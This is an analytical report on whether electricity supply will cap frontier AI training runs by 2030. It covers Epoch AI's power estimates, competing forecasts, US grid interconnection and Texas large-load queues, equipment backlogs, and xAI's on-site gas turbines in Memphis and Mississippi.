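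Ketchum made claims about both delay and cost. In March he had already named permitting, transmission and labor as the obstacles to growth, according to Micek (2024). His doubts about gas call for some caution because renewables were his company's main business. Good (2024) reports that he called NextEra's already connected renewable plants an enormous advantage in winning data center customers. Two years later NextEra was building gas plants itself and concentrating on data center hubs of 2 to 5 GW, according to Energy Central's *NextEra contracted 4 GW of new generation projects in Q1*. Epoch AI's August 2024 estimate that single sites could reach several gigawatts by 2030 relied partly on Ketchum's impression and a customer's hopes for Stargate, both of which it cited as support.

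In September 2024 OpenAI asked the White House to help it build 5 GW data centers. *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) reports that each would hold 2 million AI chips. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, about what Epoch AI's overhead factors give for a chip rated at 1,000 watts, so the planned power was at least consistent with the planned number of chips.

Reactions to the 5 GW proposal included the closest thing that year to a claim that power would cap training runs. Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of technology, asked how many grids could constantly spare as much power as Miami uses. This is a good objection to drawing 5 GW from existing plants, but it does not apply to a developer who builds new ones. Joe Dominguez, the head of the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, went further and said that, "as an engineer", he did not believe the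 proposal was feasible. He had little obvious reason to talk down demand for electricity, since Constellation sells it and had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft.

Meyer gives no calculation to support the doubt. Dominguez then said the plan was "certainly" impossible in the time that national security required, so he was more confident about the delay than about the cap. He had also heard that Altman wanted five to seven of these data centers, so it is unclear whether he was judging one 5 GW site or a program of up to 35 GW.

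## Epoch AI's calculations of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, a month before OpenAI took its 5 GW plan to the White House, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The paper estimated in detail how much power a training run might need by then and how much the United States could supply. It also estimated the largest run that the likely supply of power, chips and training data would allow, and checked whether communication delays between chips would be an obstacle. Power looked most likely to be the first limit, but the paper concluded that the growth could continue to the end of the decade.

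### The power a 2030 run would need

The calculation starts from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 MW and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 each year for six years, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. That would be 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the same multiple by which GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

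With the same chips and methods, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW, more than a tenth of all the generating capacity in the United States. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed. The work chips did per watt was growing 28% a year, which would make them about 4 times as efficient by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would halve the power needed. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, which would triple their length, from Llama's 72 days to about seven months.

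Together these changes divide the power by 4 × 2 × 3, or 24. A run 5,000 times larger would then need about 208 times Llama's power, which is 5.6 GW. Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW.

The tripled run length is the least certain of the three factors because competition may keep runs short. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same computation would need 17 GW. If runs got longer but the switch to 8-bit numbers saved no power, it would need 11 GW.

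Even 6 GW would be extraordinary for one computation. The largest factories, such as aluminum smelters, need about 1 GW.

### What one site could supply

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. The low end came from Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, although two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW because they thought the arrangement avoided a fair share of the grid's costs. The high end was the size that Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly discussed for Stargate.

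A campus much larger than Amazon's would have trouble getting all its power from a single adjacent plant. At least 27 American plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW, and the largest, the Grand Coulee Dam, had 6.8 GW, but long-term contracts probably covered much of their output. Epoch AI found only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and one of them took about five years from permit to completion. A training site above 3 GW would therefore probably have to draw on the grid, where several plants could supply it together.

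Epoch AI used Northern Virginia to estimate how much power a local grid might supply. Nearly 300 data centers there had grid connections totaling about 5 GW, and the utilities' plans implied about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought a training site was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, because it would then need more power than all the region's data centers combined.

The evidence for a 5 GW site is thin. It consists mainly of the Stargate plan and the opinion of NextEra's chief executive, and this regional total adds little to it.

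To stay on trend in 2030, a developer would also need either an unusually long training run or more than one site. A single 5 GW site would take more than 300 days to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 100 days, which was closer to the normal length, it would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or roughly a third of that. At fourfold growth a year, the developer would be about nine months behind the trend.

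### What the whole country could supply

For multi-site training, Epoch AI started with the total for all data centers in the United States and narrowed it to the share one developer could use for one run.

1. US data centers drew about 20 GW on average and used somewhere between 40% and 60% of their capacity. This put their capacity at 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI settled on 40 GW.
2. If capacity grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030.
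3. Websites, cloud services and other uses besides AI took up about 37 GW. At 8% growth a year they would need about 60 GW in 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI had at the end of 2023.
4. The largest developer might control 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to a single run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The 33% was Google's estimated share of all AI chips at the start of 2024, though the researchers thought the true share could be between 20% and 50%. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb. If a company uses as much compute to run last year's models as it used to train them, and its training compute quadruples each year, training takes four-fifths of the total.

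The trend could continue, since 8 GW is more than the 6 GW it requires, but only if one developer concentrated its computing far more than companies did in 2024. Llama's 27 MW was about 1% of the 3 GW that American AI data centers had, while a 6 GW run would take up 20% of the 30 GW expected in 2030. The 8 GW estimate therefore assumes that a company puts nearly all its computing into one model.

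Few other countries could supply 30 GW to AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that is about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of the United Kingdom's.

### How far the answer moves

The 30 GW left for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either has a large effect on it. Forecasts of growth in non-AI data center use ranged from 8% to 11% a year. At 11%, non-AI uses would take about 70 GW in 2030, leaving 20 GW for AI. The largest training run could then use 5 GW, which is less than the trend requires.

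Growth in total capacity matters even more. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. The table below changes only this rate and rounds capacity to the nearest 10 GW, as Epoch AI did. The last column assumes that 6 GW is enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Yearly growth in US data center capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 GW | 10 GW | 3 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
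| 15% (Epoch AI's choice) | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 20% | 120 GW | 60 GW | 16 GW | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 30% | 190 GW | 130 GW | 34 GW | 1 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

When Epoch AI let the other inputs vary too, it got an 80% range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, compute grows by that factor of 100 in only about 40 months, so power would stop the trend between about 2028 and late 2031.

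The central rate of 15% came from utilities and analysts. In Northern Virginia, Dominion was planning for 10% to 15% and a smaller utility expected 17%, while Goldman Sachs forecast 15%. All of these rates were lower than the growth in North American capacity from 2019 to 2023, which was about 20% a year, and the 32% a year that construction plans implied for 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI chose the slower rate because it did not know how much more power an aggressive building effort could deliver. It made what it called a conservative assumption, that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

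By treating utilities' forecasts as a limit on supply, Epoch AI partly assumed the ceiling it reported. A utility's forecast reflects the demand it expects to serve, which may be far less than the most it could build for. Forecasts can also change quickly. Epoch AI noted a 17-fold increase in 18 months in Georgia Power's estimate of the electricity it would need.

There is still a reasonable case for doing so, because long waits for grid equipment and connections might keep supply close to the forecasts, however much developers were willing to pay. But the calculation doesn't model those waits, so it can't show whether they would have that effect.

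The estimate also leaves out the rest of the world. Epoch AI mentioned in a footnote that developers might prefer other countries, and that China had installed more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity in a decade.

### Why power came first

Epoch AI expressed every limit as the largest training run it would allow in 2030. These are its 80% ranges:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
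| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Power had the lowest ceiling, but the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP projected from the trend lies within both power ranges. Epoch AI could therefore expect power to be the first limit and still think that runs of this size were likely to be possible by 2030. If growth continued after that, power would probably be the first input to run short.

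Chips were the next limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take enough newer chips to do the work of almost 20 million H100s. Manufacturers were especially short of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to them. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, one developer could have 100 million H100 equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

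Epoch AI assumed that the chips of 2030 would be 4 times as efficient as the H100. At that efficiency, 100 million H100 equivalents would draw about 43 GW, more than five times the 8 GW that one developer could expect to have.

Epoch AI nevertheless thought that power might be "more malleable" than chips. Fewer companies control chip production than energy production, and new chip factories need enormous investment and very specialized workers. The energy industry had also expanded on this scale before, when the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI believed that suppliers could add 100 GW for AI if they planned three to five years ahead. If developers ordered early enough, chips could become the binding limit instead. Power would therefore hold back the largest runs mainly if developers and utilities started building too late.

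### What it would cost to build the power

Epoch AI did not expect money to be the obstacle. It estimated that new gas plants with carbon capture, which traps the carbon dioxide from the exhaust, would add at most 20% to the cost of H100s. It assumed that such a plant would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt to build and that developers would pay 17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nine months of electricity.

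Without carbon capture, a plant would cost about $900 per kilowatt, and its electricity would cost about half as much as with capture. The same method then gives a cost of roughly $2,500 per chip, or 8% of the $30,000 price of an H100.

Epoch AI calculated the rise to 40% by 2030 from two trends. Compute per dollar was doubling every two years, so after six years a dollar would buy 8 times as much. Compute per watt was doubling every three years, so each operation would need a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore draw twice as much power.

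These figures hold only if developers can keep buying power plants at 2024 prices. Epoch AI thought that going far beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort, and nobody had yet used carbon capture at scale on gas plants. Still, power would cost as much as the chips only if the estimates were very wrong.

### The forecast of August 2025

A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in the white paper *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training run would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

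The researchers again divided the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length, but gave each rate a range. Compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9 a year, with 4.2 as the best estimate. Efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year, including the gain from 8-bit numbers, and runs would get 10% to 20% longer each year. The researchers repeated the calculation many times with random values from these ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In the median result, power would grow by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

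EPRI describes the starting point as around 100 MW in early 2025, but its trend line was at about 80 MW then. Five years of growth from 80 MW reproduces the published range, with 4 GW at the low rate, 9.5 GW at the median and 16 GW at the high rate. The largest known run, Grok 3, drew 150 MW. Starting from there would give 8 to 31 GW, but EPRI preferred the trend line because a few record-setting runs are a less reliable guide than a larger set of models.

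Most of the inputs had barely changed since 2024. Compute was growing at almost the same rate, and the eightfold efficiency gain that Epoch AI had assumed over six years works out to 41% a year, near the middle of the new range. But the starting point was higher. On the 2024 assumptions, power would have grown about 2.4-fold a year from Llama's 27 MW, reaching about 40 MW by early 2025, half the new trend line's value.

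The researchers also expected run lengths to grow more slowly. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and competitors were releasing new models every few months. At 15% growth a year, a typical large run would last 200 days by 2030.

This is why most of the new forecast range lies above the historical trend of 2.2 times a year. If that trend continues, the result is the low end of the range. To reach the higher figures, developers would have to expand their clusters faster than before, solely to make up for the slower growth in run length. They might well let compute grow more slowly instead, so the low end looks like the safer forecast.

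The 2025 paper's range of 4 to 16 GW is a forecast of demand. Epoch AI warned that the work did not model the bottlenecks in supplying the power in any detail, and that the upper end in particular might not be feasible by 2030. The forecast is best compared with the 6 GW of demand that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Epoch AI also estimated a supply of 2 to 45 GW that year, which the 2025 paper did not revisit.

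EPRI estimated how much capacity the American AI industry might want. It started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, assumed that half was in the United States, and tried several growth rates. It got 60 GW for the United States in 2030 by extending the growth in installed chips, and 50 GW by assuming that the largest technology companies kept raising their capital spending by 40% a year. If spending grew only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, the result was 30 GW, the same as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of supply. If all 50 GW were built, a developer with the earlier 26% share could put 13 GW into a run, enough for the median forecast.

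A month after the white paper, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put the largest run at about 10 GW, but said that going beyond a few gigawatts by 2030 might prove impossible. Such forecasts differ partly because "by 2030" can mean the beginning or the end of the year. When power more than doubles each year, a forecast for the end of 2030 should be more than twice as high as one for the beginning.

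### Are other forecasts independent?

Several other groups arrived at similar numbers. RAND, an American policy research organization, estimated in 2025 that a single training run could need up to 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) also estimates that all AI data centers together could need 68 GW by 2027 and as much as 327 GW by 2030.

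According to EPRI, RAND took its growth rate of 70% a year from Epoch AI's 2024 work on chip production, so RAND's totals are not a fully independent check. Increasing RAND's 2027 figure of 68 GW by 70% a year for three years gives 334 GW, very close to its figure for 2030. EPRI applied the same rate to its own starting point and got 140 GW worldwide, so most of the difference comes from how fast RAND expected AI capacity to grow before 2027. RAND's estimate of 8 GW for a single run and Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW both depend on training compute continuing to grow on trend.

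*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) comes closer to an independent check because it tracks the size of computing clusters instead of inferring power from the compute behind published models. If the trends it found continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. EPRI estimates that the power of the leading clusters in this dataset grew by a factor of 1.95 a year, slower than the trend for models, but the clusters started from a higher level. xAI had expanded its Memphis site to 300 MW by May 2025, and doubling that five times gives 9.6 GW.

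Even here the researchers overlap. Konstantin Pilz led the work on both the RAND report and the cluster dataset, and Epoch AI thanked him for his help in 2024.

An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimated each cluster's power demand by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and the building's overhead. It found that demand grew 2.2 times a year and projected a 1 GW training run in 2028. At that rate, a run would need about 5 GW in 2030. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, thought that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require 5 GW clusters within five years.

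These estimates for 2030, from 5 to 10 GW, are close mainly because they extend much the same growth in AI computing. Their agreement makes a simple arithmetic error less likely, but it is little evidence of whether the growth will last or whether utilities can deliver the power.

*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, deals more directly with supply. In its most aggressive scenario, AI data centers would add 83.7 GW of demand to the American grid by 2030. CSIS judged that the industry could probably find the money and chips for this, and that power would be the main difficulty.

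## Why new grid power takes years: queues, lines, transformers and turbines

Epoch AI's calculations left out the waits for new plants, lines and equipment, some of which have since been measured. A gigawatt campus may need new power plants, transmission lines and a substation, and the grid operator has to study how each would affect the rest of the system. Some of this work happens in parallel, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits.

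### Power plants waiting to connect

*Queued Up* is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of the American generator queue. The July 1, 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, counted 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries waiting at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier and down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The median time from application to a signed connection agreement was still well over three years in 2025, and the median from application to operation was more than five. In 2005 a typical project spent 20 months in the queue, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association.

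More than half of the wait therefore seems to pass before the developer has a contract. The studies are slow partly because the operator bases each one on the upgrades planned for earlier projects, and may have to redo it when one of those projects drops out. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242 MW wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating.

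In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, told grid operators to study projects in groups and to charge deposits and withdrawal penalties. There are signs that this is working. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that projects completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Developers who gave up did so after 21 months, down from 40 in 2024, which leaves fewer studies to redo. But the 4.8 years covers only projects that reached operation, most of which must have applied around 2021, so it is a poor guide to how long a plant that applies now will wait.

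The size of the queue is an even worse guide to progress. PJM, the largest American grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. Its generator queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and then more than 200 GW of new projects qualified for study. Some of the drop was administrative, because PJM made developers in its old queue reapply by late April 2026 and removed 353 projects, totaling 43 GW, that had not.

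Most projects in the queue will never produce electricity. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was running. More than 40% of capacity with a signed connection agreement still drops out, so a shortage of agreements cannot be the only obstacle. A developer also needs land, permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for the power.

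### The Texas queue for large users

The best-known figures for data centers come from Texas, where the grid operator ERCOT had 63 GW of large-load requests at the end of 2024. By November 2025 it had 226 GW (Latitude Media, *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*), while developers had added only about 23 GW of generation in 2024 and 2025. The large-load queue reached about 410 GW in early 2026 (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*) and 474 GW in June (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). About 90% of the June total was for data centers.

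Very little of this was close to using electricity. ERCOT (2026) sorted the requests by stage in April:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW |
| Studies under review | 93.7 GW |
| Connection requirements met | 22 GW |
| Approved to switch on but not operating | 3.2 GW |
| Running | 5.9 GW |

Until recently, a speculator could enter the queue by filling out a form, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). Serious companies also inflate the queue. A company that wants one 1 GW campus but applies at five sites adds 5 GW to the queue and only 1 GW to future demand. If three developers hope to rent a building to the same AI company, each may file a separate request. Long waits make the problem worse because they make a place in line more valuable and lead developers to apply before they have customers.

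These requests also distort forecasts. In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast in which peak demand rose from a record of 85.5 GW to 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT considered these figures too high. Eli Rubin of EBW Analytics, an energy consultancy, called a tripling within three years "all but physically impossible", according to Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak*. ERCOT (2026) proposed either scaling the forecast down in proportion to the share of earlier projects that had switched on as planned, or counting only the projects in its next round of studies.

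Texas regulators approved that round, called Batch Zero, in June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). ERCOT will study the projects together and tell each developer how much power its site may draw in each year from 2028 to 2032, which upgrades the site needs and what the developer must pay. To qualify, a project needed an earlier grid study and a technical model of how the site would respond to disturbances. In July, projects totaling about 205 GW appeared to qualify. Another 274 GW had no suitable study, and 20 GW dropped out because the developers had not submitted a model.

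Developers also have to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. This should discourage speculative applicants, but it is a small sum for a large AI company. A 1.2 GW campus like OpenAI's in Abilene would need a $60 million deposit, and Works in Progress puts the cost of that project at well over $40 billion. A company could afford to hold places at several such sites.

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and said that no data center project could move forward until it was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*. In effect, this put a temporary moratorium on connections in the state that had been the easiest place to build. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, according to Cobler (2026), *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*. Auditors are checking for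 leases and equipment orders and visiting some sites, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT aimed to finish by December 10. When the audit began, ERCOT had not asked to postpone the Batch Zero results, due on April 9, 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

Even if most requests in the queue are never built, the rest could still include a lot of demand on the scale of AI training. Henry's *Large Load Update* lists 80 projects above 1 GW each at a time when ERCOT had just over 200 GW of requests under study. If only one in ten of those projects were built, Texas alone would have eight gigawatt-scale sites.

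Even real projects may use less power than they request. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that large loads with permission to switch on totaled 9,042 MW, while their highest observed monthly use was 3,883 MW. Some of those sites had not opened yet, and others were probably still adding computers.

### Transmission lines

Forecasters in 2024 commonly allowed about ten years to plan and build a new transmission line. Before construction, planners have to show that the line is needed, and the utility then has to design it, choose a route, get licenses and acquire rights to the land. Each landowner and county along the route can object. If the line crosses several states, their regulators may also disagree about who should pay.

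Recent figures from Texas suggest that many grid projects take less time. At the start of February 2026, the state's transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction totaled about $32.6 billion, according to ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026). Utilities planned to put $7.5 billion worth of these projects into service during the rest of the year. At that pace, they would finish them all in about four years.

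The ten-year figure may still be right, because such a list can include upgrades to existing lines and substations, which are quicker than a long new line, and it leaves out the time proposals spend under review. At the end of May, ERCOT was reviewing proposals worth another $29 billion. A training campus that needs only a short line to an existing high-voltage route could connect much sooner than one that needs a new route across the state.

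Transmission construction also delays power plants. In a survey that Works in Progress cites, power developers named it as the most common cause of project delays. In *DOE's Office of Electricity Publishes 2026 Draft National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), the US Department of Energy found a "pressing need" for more lines and gave data centers as one reason.

### Transformers, breakers and turbines

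Even with a signed agreement and a nearby line, a site cannot draw grid power until its substation has its main power transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. Manufacturers usually build the largest transformers to order, so a utility cannot take one from a warehouse when demand jumps.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers, write in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that all data center operators have had a utility delay power it had promised. For example, a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then says it can deliver only in 2029 because the transformers, the breakers or sometimes the network upgrades will not be ready. The two-year delay is an illustration, since the researchers give no average. They add that developers increasingly have to post large guarantees, while many utilities pay no penalty for being late.

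Developers can shorten the wait by ordering equipment before they have permission to connect. Batch Zero encourages this by asking for purchase orders or delivery schedules as evidence that a project is serious. But a developer may pay for a transformer and then receive less power than it needs, or none for several years.

Gas turbines are a bottleneck in generating the electricity itself. Gas plants can run day and night, so developers have turned to them as demand from data centers has grown. Gas capacity in the American generator queue rose 66% between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 305 GW. Mulder and Essig (2026) report in *Gas power leapfrogs wind for first time in 10 years* that in Texas it overtook wind for the first time in ten years.

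Few of these plants will open soon. Developers planned to complete 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026). At that rate, building everything in the gas queue would take 48 years. The United States built gas plants much faster in the early 2000s, but to match that pace again, it would need manufacturers to produce many more turbines.

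Dubach puts the wait for the largest turbines at up to six years. A utility that ordered one in late 2026 and waited that long would receive it in late 2032, well after the period Epoch AI examined.

The backlog has hindered data centers less than it has hindered utilities. GE Vernova and Siemens, the leading makers of large turbines, have limited output, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that developers got around this more easily than many had feared, by buying smaller engines, turbines and fuel cells from other companies for use on site. They also warn that orders for large turbines might be near a temporary peak. If so, waits could shorten after 2026, though plants that depend on existing orders would not be finished any sooner.

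### How much firm capacity is left

In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues combined several of these delays in a model of the American grid. They tracked 40,000 generating units and estimated, quarter by quarter, when new ones would start operating. They counted only each unit's firm capacity, because a solar farm may produce nothing at peak demand and a battery runs down after a few hours. They then subtracted peak demand and the required reserve from the total to calculate the remaining headroom.

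A grid with a peak demand of 100 GW and a required 15% reserve needs 115 GW of firm capacity. If it has 117 GW, its headroom is 2 GW, and a data center that draws 1 GW at the peak would use 1.15 GW of that.

In the model, net new firm capacity is barely 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. This is far below the record 86 GW that developers planned to add in 2026, because it subtracts plants that close and because most of the planned additions are solar farms, batteries and wind farms, whose firm capacity is much lower than their maximum output. With a 15% reserve, 15 GW would support about 13 GW of new peak demand a year, which data centers would have to share with factories, homes and other users.

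SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. On these figures, headroom was already close to zero in mid-2026 and would turn negative by 2027. Negative headroom means the grid has less reserve than its operators require. This does not mean there will be blackouts, but it gives operators good reason to refuse or delay new customers who want uninterrupted power.

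The prediction of a shortfall is more convincing than its date. Data centers often draw much less than their full capacity, and if the new ones drew 60% of it at peak times, the 21 GW of 2026 would add less than 13 GW to demand. The later shortfall is harder to dismiss, since even half of 84 GW is twice the firm capacity added in the model in 2030. But it depends on an extraordinary demand forecast. EPRI's estimates for 2030 put all American AI capacity at 30 to 60 GW, less than SemiAnalysis expects developers to add in that year alone. SemiAnalysis also sells access to the underlying data, so outsiders cannot easily check its assumptions.

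PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In 2025 it could not buy enough capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress. Electricity suppliers in the region paid $14.7 billion at auction that year, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

The evidence from Texas is less clear. ERCOT's December 2025 adequacy report showed reserves becoming insufficient from 2028, mainly because of large loads, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). But speculative requests had inflated the report's estimate of demand. ERCOT (2026) got permission to skip its next adequacy report, due in May, because it first had to correct the load forecast.

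A 5 GW campus running at full power would need 5.75 GW of firm capacity with the same reserve, which is more than a third of the national limit of 15 GW a year. A 1 GW campus would need less than a tenth. Under this model, a developer is therefore unlikely to get several gigawatts from the grid quickly, but some gigawatt sites are feasible, particularly those whose owners had already secured their connections.

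### Too few plants or too few connections?

Works in Progress argues that America already has the electricity its data centers need but cannot deliver it to them. Grids are built for the few hours of highest demand each year, so much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Nationwide, congested lines and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, because operators had to run expensive plants near customers when the lines couldn't carry power from cheaper plants farther away.

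The idle capacity can serve a data center that agrees to cut its use during a heat wave, when the other plants are already running, but not one that wants full power then. SemiAnalysis is asking how much uninterrupted demand the grid can serve, and spare electricity at three in the morning does not add to that amount, so the two accounts can both be right about the same grid.

They can also describe the same shortage. Works in Progress estimates that PJM's $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if the grid had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. On that account, PJM lacks power plants because its queue is slow, and fixing the queue would lead to more plants.

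Texas offers a way to test whether slow queues are the main cause of power shortages. It lets power plants start operating before all the related grid upgrades are complete, and its queue moves faster than any other in the country. In 2025 it signed connection agreements for more than 30 GW of generation. If Texas still runs short of firm capacity once ERCOT has removed the speculative demand from its forecast, a slow queue cannot be the main reason there. Something else, such as a lack of turbines or buyers, would be keeping developers with agreements from building.

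Nationally, 536 GW of proposed capacity had a draft or signed connection agreement at the end of 2025. The share that opens over the next few years, and the reasons the rest doesn't, would be better evidence than the size of either queue. Prices can also help distinguish a shortage of plants, which raises the price of capacity throughout a region, from a shortage of lines, which makes electricity expensive on only one side of the bottleneck.

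The April 2027 Batch Zero results should provide the most direct evidence about data centers. ERCOT will have to list the lines and substations that prevent it from giving each site the power it requested. If upgrading them would let ERCOT deliver most of that power, and the corrected forecast shows enough plants to supply it, Works in Progress will have been right about Texas. If the lines could carry the power but plants could not reliably supply it, Texas will have the shortage that SemiAnalysis describes.

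## On-site gas power, from Memphis in 2024 to gigawatt plants in 2026

A developer that generates electricity on site does not have to wait for new transmission lines or the grid operator's studies. Elon Musk's xAI generated power on site in Memphis in 2024 with rented gas turbines. Within two years, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also arranged on-site generation. On-site power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, and the permits and pipelines it needs can also cause delays.

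### The first Memphis site

In 2024 xAI built Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in four months. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how the company powered it. To avoid waiting for new turbines, xAI rented truck-mounted ones of 16 MW each. It also used 34 truck-mounted piston engines from VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from its own generators. Crews can install such machines within weeks. Once the grid connection arrived, the generators could become the site's backup. Developers call this approach bridge power.

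xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis before it had permits for them. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought the pollution, and Shelby County eventually permitted 15 turbines. Owen (2026) reports in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* that 35 were running, but this source is a blogger's summary of a CNBC film.

### Across the Mississippi border

For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers and the power plant in different states. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. The generators are just south of the border in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) point out in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that this moved the air permit out of Shelby County. Mississippi's environmental regulator confirmed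 in a letter on July 29, 2025 that portable turbines could run for up to 12 months without a permit, and the first turbines arrived three days later.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, lists the size, arrival date and retirement date of every temporary turbine. Adding them up gives the growth of the plant, and its planned decline:

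| Date | Temporary turbines | Rated power |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW |
| Early January 2026 | 27 | 576 MW |
| End of April 2026 | 43 | 1,041 MW |
| End of May 2026 | 58 | 1,461 MW |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW |
| End of August 2026 (scheduled) | 58 | 1,486 MW |
| Start of January 2027 (scheduled) | 42 | 1,200 MW |

Between late March and mid-July 2026, xAI added 1,200 MW of on-site gas capacity. A power plant that joined the US queue to connect to the grid at the same time could expect to wait years. The data center drew less than the on-site plant's rated capacity because some turbines have to be kept as spares.

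The public learned of this growth late. Stanciuc (2026) reports that emails from regulators showed xAI had 59 turbines without permits, about twice as many as it had admitted to (*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) objected that officials held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected communities. Supply problems then delayed some permanent turbines, so in July the state let 13 of the temporary ones stay beyond their 12 months, until the end of December. xAI promised to bring in no more temporary turbines and to retire the last of them by July 2027.

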